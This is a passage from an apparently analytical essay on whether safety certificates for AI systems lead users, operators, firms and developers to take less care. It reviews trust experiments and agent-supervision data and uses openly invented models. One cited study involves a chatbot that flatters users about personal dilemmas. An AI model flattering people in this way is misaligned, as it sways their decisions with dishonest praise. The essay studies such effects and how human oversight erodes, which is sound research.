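*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this question. The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. Some got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. Some read that TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars, had certified the AI, and others read that the AI came with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The rest got a human adviser.

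The proof made no measurable difference to trust. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the verified AI at 3.04 and in the AI with no quality information at 3.16. They entrusted an average of about €56,000 to the verified AI, €54,500 to the certified one and €51,700 to the one with no quality information, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Tausch and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that the median investment was €65,000 with the verified AI and €50,000 with the others. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because people favoured round numbers and a few different answers can then move the median a long way. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that verification could have changed the typical investment by anywhere from −€3,000 to +€12,000. The study doesn't rule out a moderate effect, and people might behave differently with their own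 money.

One imaginary result affected participants' opinions far more than a mathematical proof did. Participants rated all three AI advisers about equally dependable, at 4.4 on a seven-point scale. The researchers then told half the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Average ratings were 4.9 after a gain and 3.4 after a loss, even though the researchers had said that the market was partly responsible.

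### Stated trust and actual care

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether certificates raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally made no difference to trust, although people who trusted the institution behind the seal also trusted the AI more. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high.

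*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent evidence. In three experiments, 128, 232 and 846 people imagined using an AI system, such as one that screens job applications. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation that experts had checked the system against European criteria. In all three experiments, the label raised people's stated trust in the system and their stated intention to use it.

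On a seven-point scale, the label raised people's intention to use the AI by more than two points in the second experiment, which recruited people through social media and direct messages. It raised it by less than one point in the third, whose participants resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. In the third experiment, participants who saw no label read that the system had not received one. Some of the difference may therefore reflect distrust of an uncertified system instead of extra trust in a certified one.

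People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. In a warehouse with certified and uncertified robots, workers might keep further away from the uncertified ones if they could tell them apart. This would be an unplanned benefit of the certificate.

None of this shows that people take less care. Someone can be more willing to use an AI system and still check its work just as closely. To find risk compensation, researchers have to measure something that people could do less carefully, and a job applicant can't supervise the system that screens her.

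OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary, describes an academic experiment that came closer. The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification initially made them more trusting and less vigilant, but these effects weakened once they had used the system. The summary is not strong evidence, but the result fits how strongly the imaginary investors responded to gains and losses.

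Even if the certificate's effect fades, people may not become careful again. A worker who has watched the robot stop 200 times no longer needs a certificate to trust it. But she has mostly seen ordinary crossings, from which she can learn little about what will happen when she steps out at 2.5 m.

### Whether "verified" sounds like "safe"

Hedlund's second condition requires that people feel safer or find that the certificate changes how their task goes. They may feel safer than they should if they remember the word "verified" but forget the certificate's assumptions.

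The robo-adviser experiment gives some reason for concern. People with the verified AI felt that they understood their adviser better than people who had no information about its quality, scoring 3.30 against 2.95 on a five-point scale. Tausch and colleagues regard this as a possible benefit, because people use a system better when they understand it. But they did not measure whether people actually understood the adviser better. The proof in the story covered whether the AI took account of a customer's preferences, such as avoiding risk, but not whether the investments would make money. Yet the notice contained a promise of "formal guarantees for its correct functioning", which a customer could easily take to mean more than the proof established.

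Shoppers have made this kind of mistake with other seals. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which shoppers who saw WebTrust, a seal covering online shops' business and security practices, expected better products. Verification may be especially easy to misread, since participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues understood verification seals the least of all the seals but wanted verification the most.

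The wording of a label can also affect how people feel about a system without changing how they judge it in particular situations. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) reports an experiment in which 478 people were given guidelines for AI in cars that used one word or the other. "Trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but did not significantly change people's judgements of three specific scenarios. A worker might likewise feel more warmly towards a robot labelled "trustworthy" and still step back when it approaches.

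Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, object to the word "verified" when the claim is that an AI agent is doing what its user wants. A computer can check whether a purchase stays within a budget, but it can't check in the same way whether the purchase is what the customer had in mind, because nobody has formally defined that. Their example is Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google that uses cryptography to enforce limits such as the amount, the merchant and the time. Its name could suggest that the agent has also been proved to understand the request. The warning is reasonable, though they did not test how people read the name.

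Firms can lose sight of assumptions too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that a component can meet its specification and still be part of an unsafe system. It also warns that accepting a manufacturer's claim of a low failure rate gives people a false sense of control. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8, it told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed. Boeing had no formal certificate of the kind discussed here, but a firm could make the same mistake by relying on a robot's certificate after moving the robot from a warehouse with wide aisles to one with narrow aisles.

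Developers are better placed to know what the proof assumes, but they may already have been confident before there was a proof. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, said trust was not a problem for him as a developer because he chose the model himself. If other developers feel the same way, a certificate may not make them feel much safer.

### How closely people supervise AI

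End users and operators can save time and effort by checking less. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries and reports without checking them further. The paper also cites research in which prompts that made people think harder reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but people found them less useful than a quick and easy interface.

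The 22 people said this without seeing any certificate. That suggests a strong motive to skip checks, but it also limits how much a certificate could change their behaviour, because someone who already checks nothing can't check less.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better data on what operators do. It examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing software. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can let the agent act without approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

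Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. New users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it happens.

These figures show how people responded to experience, not to certificates. They may also partly reflect who kept using the product. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised loosely from the start. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted in time to prevent harm.

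Even so, they are good evidence that operators of this kind have both the motive and the freedom to supervise less. Anthropic also reports that, on its platform for outside developers, people had some involvement in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, whether or not anyone feels safer.

An employer could remove some of this freedom by requiring operators to approve every action, but Bhatia and Neuman point out that frequent requests for confirmation can train people to approve them without thinking.

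### Firms can take less care or do more

A firm with a certified robot can use up the safety gain in two main ways, by using the robot less carefully or by using it more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on insuring advanced AI, makes the same distinction between the care taken in an activity and the amount of it.

The warehouse could take less care by adding shelves, which would double the close crossings to 1,000 and lead to 10 contacts. Or it could keep the layout and run the robot for a second shift, which would get twice as much work done. There would then be 20,000 crossings, 1,000 of them close, and again 10 contacts. As with the roofers, f depends on the measure used. Per year, it is −0.53 in both cases, but per crossing it is 0 for the second shift.

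Firms have clear motives for both, and they control the layout, staffing and pace of work. Insurance could strengthen the motive if the insurer pays for injuries, but it could also weaken the motive, because an insurer that wants to avoid claims may require wider aisles. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance makes an activity safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages.

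Kroll and colleagues give several examples of organisations in aircraft, finance and other industries that neglected safety under business pressure. These examples apply to AI certificates only by analogy, and don't show how firms respond to them. The analogy is fairly strong because the motives are ordinary. A firm that paid extra for a certified robot will want a return, and the easiest way to get one is to have the robot do more work per hour.

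### Developers who compete on performance

A developer can use a safety improvement to build a more capable but riskier system. Robert Trager and co-authors have modelled this as a tradeoff between safety and performance. A much simpler model, with invented formulas, shows how competition can cancel a safety gain.

Two developers compete for a market worth V. Each chooses a level of performance p, and its chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. Higher performance also brings more risk, r·p, and an accident would cost the developer L. If its rival's performance is q, a little more performance is worth V·q/(p + q)² to the developer and costs it L·r. The developers face the same choice, so they end up with the same performance, at which

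V/(4p) = L·r, or p = V/(4·L·r).

Now a certified component halves r. Both developers double their performance, so the risk r·p is unchanged and f is −1. Neither developer gains an advantage over the other, although their customers get a better product.

The offset is smaller if performance also has other costs, such as computing power. Suppose these add k per unit of performance, and that L·r initially equals k. Halving r then cuts the total cost per unit by only a quarter, from 2k to 1.5k. Performance rises by a third, risk falls by 33% instead of 50%, and f is −0.33.

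In this model, developers who bear almost none of the cost of accidents hardly compensate for a safer component. Risk has little effect on their choice of performance, so reducing it hardly changes that choice, and f is close to 0. A low f therefore doesn't show that a developer is responsible, since a developer who was never careful would also have one.

Bhatia and Neuman make a similar argument about automatic rollback, which undoes an AI agent's actions after a mistake. Developers have to decide how sure an agent must be about what the user wants before it acts. If it asks too often, users get annoyed. Once mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let the agent act on weaker guesses and fail more often.

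For example, an agent might make 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks. Rollback undoes nine out of ten, which leaves 2 lasting mistakes. If the developers then let the agent guess more freely and it makes 100 mistakes, 10 of them last. Rollback has then reduced lasting mistakes by 50% instead of the expected 90%, so f is −0.44. The lasting mistakes could be serious, such as paying a deposit that the landlord will not return.

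These numbers are invented. Bhatia and Neuman have no data either, and they call the effect a hypothesis that nobody has measured in working systems. They suggest recording every rollback against the agent responsible, much as airlines record near misses, so that developers can't treat a mistake as having no consequences.

The argument applies to a certified backup controller. If the backup can always stop the robot safely, the robot's developers have less reason to improve the neural network that proposes its movements. This would do no harm while the world model is right. But if the model leaves out a shelf and somebody steps out from behind it, a worse network could make an accident more likely.

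### The case for checking less

It can be sensible to check a certified component less. Suppose an operator moves an hour a day from watching the robot to watching the forklifts, and the robot then causes one more contact a year while the forklifts cause three fewer. For the robot alone, f is about −0.11, because the extra contact is about a ninth of the 9.5 that the verified stop was expected to prevent. For the whole warehouse, which has two fewer contacts, f is about +0.21. A researcher who studied only the robot would record risk compensation, even though the operator had made the warehouse safer.

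The certificate can help the operator choose where to look. It covers ordinary crossings, so she can spend less time watching those and more time watching the shelves where people step out. Claude Code users who approved more actions automatically but interrupted more often may have redirected their attention in a similar way. But an operator who reads only "certified" may stop watching the robot altogether, even in the places the proof doesn't cover.

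Telling people to be suspicious is unlikely to solve this. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports on two experiments at a German research centre, in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse. People who distrust all advice can end up rejecting good advice.

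Stating a system's limits might work better, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels that disclosed the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people answered reasoning and estimation questions with AI advice. A permanent disclaimer, and two other ways of discouraging blind trust, sometimes reduced reliance on wrong answers but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

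These results are a reason to distrust surveys in which people say a warning has made them more careful. They are less relevant to a label such as "May not stop in time if you step out within 3.5 m", because a worker can look before she leaves the end of a shelf, whereas a chatbot's user can't easily tell which sentence is flattery. It is unknown whether such a label would halve the close crossings to 250, but if it did, there would be 2.5 contacts a year and f would be about +0.26.

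### An experiment to measure f

To measure f for the robot's certificate, researchers need to separate what the stop does from what people do when they hear about it. They could randomly assign warehouse workers to three versions of a virtual warehouse, where a collision hurts nobody:

- a robot without the verified stop;
- a robot with the stop, which nobody mentions;
- a robot with the stop and a notice about its certificate.

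Comparing the two groups without a notice gives the engineering effect. Comparing the two groups with the stop gives the response to the certificate. Then

f = (contacts with the stop but no notice − contacts with the stop and the notice) ÷ (contacts without the stop − contacts with the stop but no notice).

With the figures from the warehouse, this is (5 − 10) ÷ (14.5 − 5), or about −0.53.

A fourth group could see the notice with its assumptions stated, to test whether knowing the limits makes people more careful. A fifth could see the notice on a robot without the stop. This would be unethical in a real warehouse, but in a virtual one it would show how much harm false confidence can do.

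A small study would record too few contacts to measure a change reliably. If contacts rose from 5 to 10 after the notice, the difference could easily be due to chance. A rise in close crossings from 500 to 1,000 would be much easier to detect, though not as easy as if a different worker made each crossing. The researchers should also record where people look. If workers look less carefully when they step out, the risk of contact in a close crossing may rise above 1 in 100, and counting crossings alone would miss that.

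The experiment should last long enough for the novelty of both the certificate and the virtual warehouse to wear off. Workers should have a reason to hurry, such as a bonus for each load. Staff running the sessions should not know which notice each worker has seen. The researchers should score Hedlund's conditions for each group before the experiment starts.

Workers are only one of the groups that matter. The researchers could also ask warehouse managers to set the aisle width, the number of operators and the pace of work, after telling a random half of the managers that the robot has a certificate. They could then run the virtual warehouse with the managers' choices and count the contacts that result. In another test, operators could supervise several machines, only some of them certified, while the researchers count the errors the operators miss across all the machines. Tausch and colleagues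 plan a follow-up with real incentives and a fuller explanation of verification, and they also recommend studying professional buyers. Studying buyers would be especially useful here because a buyer's decision can change the risk for everyone on the floor.

### The conditions for each group

The table assumes the component carries a label naming its certificate, and that no special rules restrict what people do. "AI" means the mark is based on evidence about AI, though not always about certificates. "Analogy" means the mark is based on evidence from other fields or on reasoning from similar cases.

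The certificates appear to meet all four conditions only for firms, and that conclusion rests entirely on analogy. The main uncertainty for the other groups is whether a certificate makes end users, operators and developers feel safer or changes how they work. Bystanders will often not know about the certificate, but they may still be in danger if someone else changes their behaviour because of it. Those who notice a label might trust it too much, as pedestrians may have done at painted crosswalks.

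| Group | Visibility | Perceived benefit | Motivation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End users | Met (AI) | Unknown (AI: label experiments disagree) | Met (AI) | Met (AI) |
| Operators | Met (analogy) | Unknown (AI: data on experience only) | Met (AI) | Met (AI) |
| Firms | Met (analogy) | Met (analogy) | Met (analogy) | Met (analogy) |
| Developers | Met (AI) | Unknown (AI: interviews only) | Met (analogy) | Met (analogy) |
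| Bystanders | Not met (analogy) | Unknown (analogy) | Unknown (analogy) | Met (analogy) |
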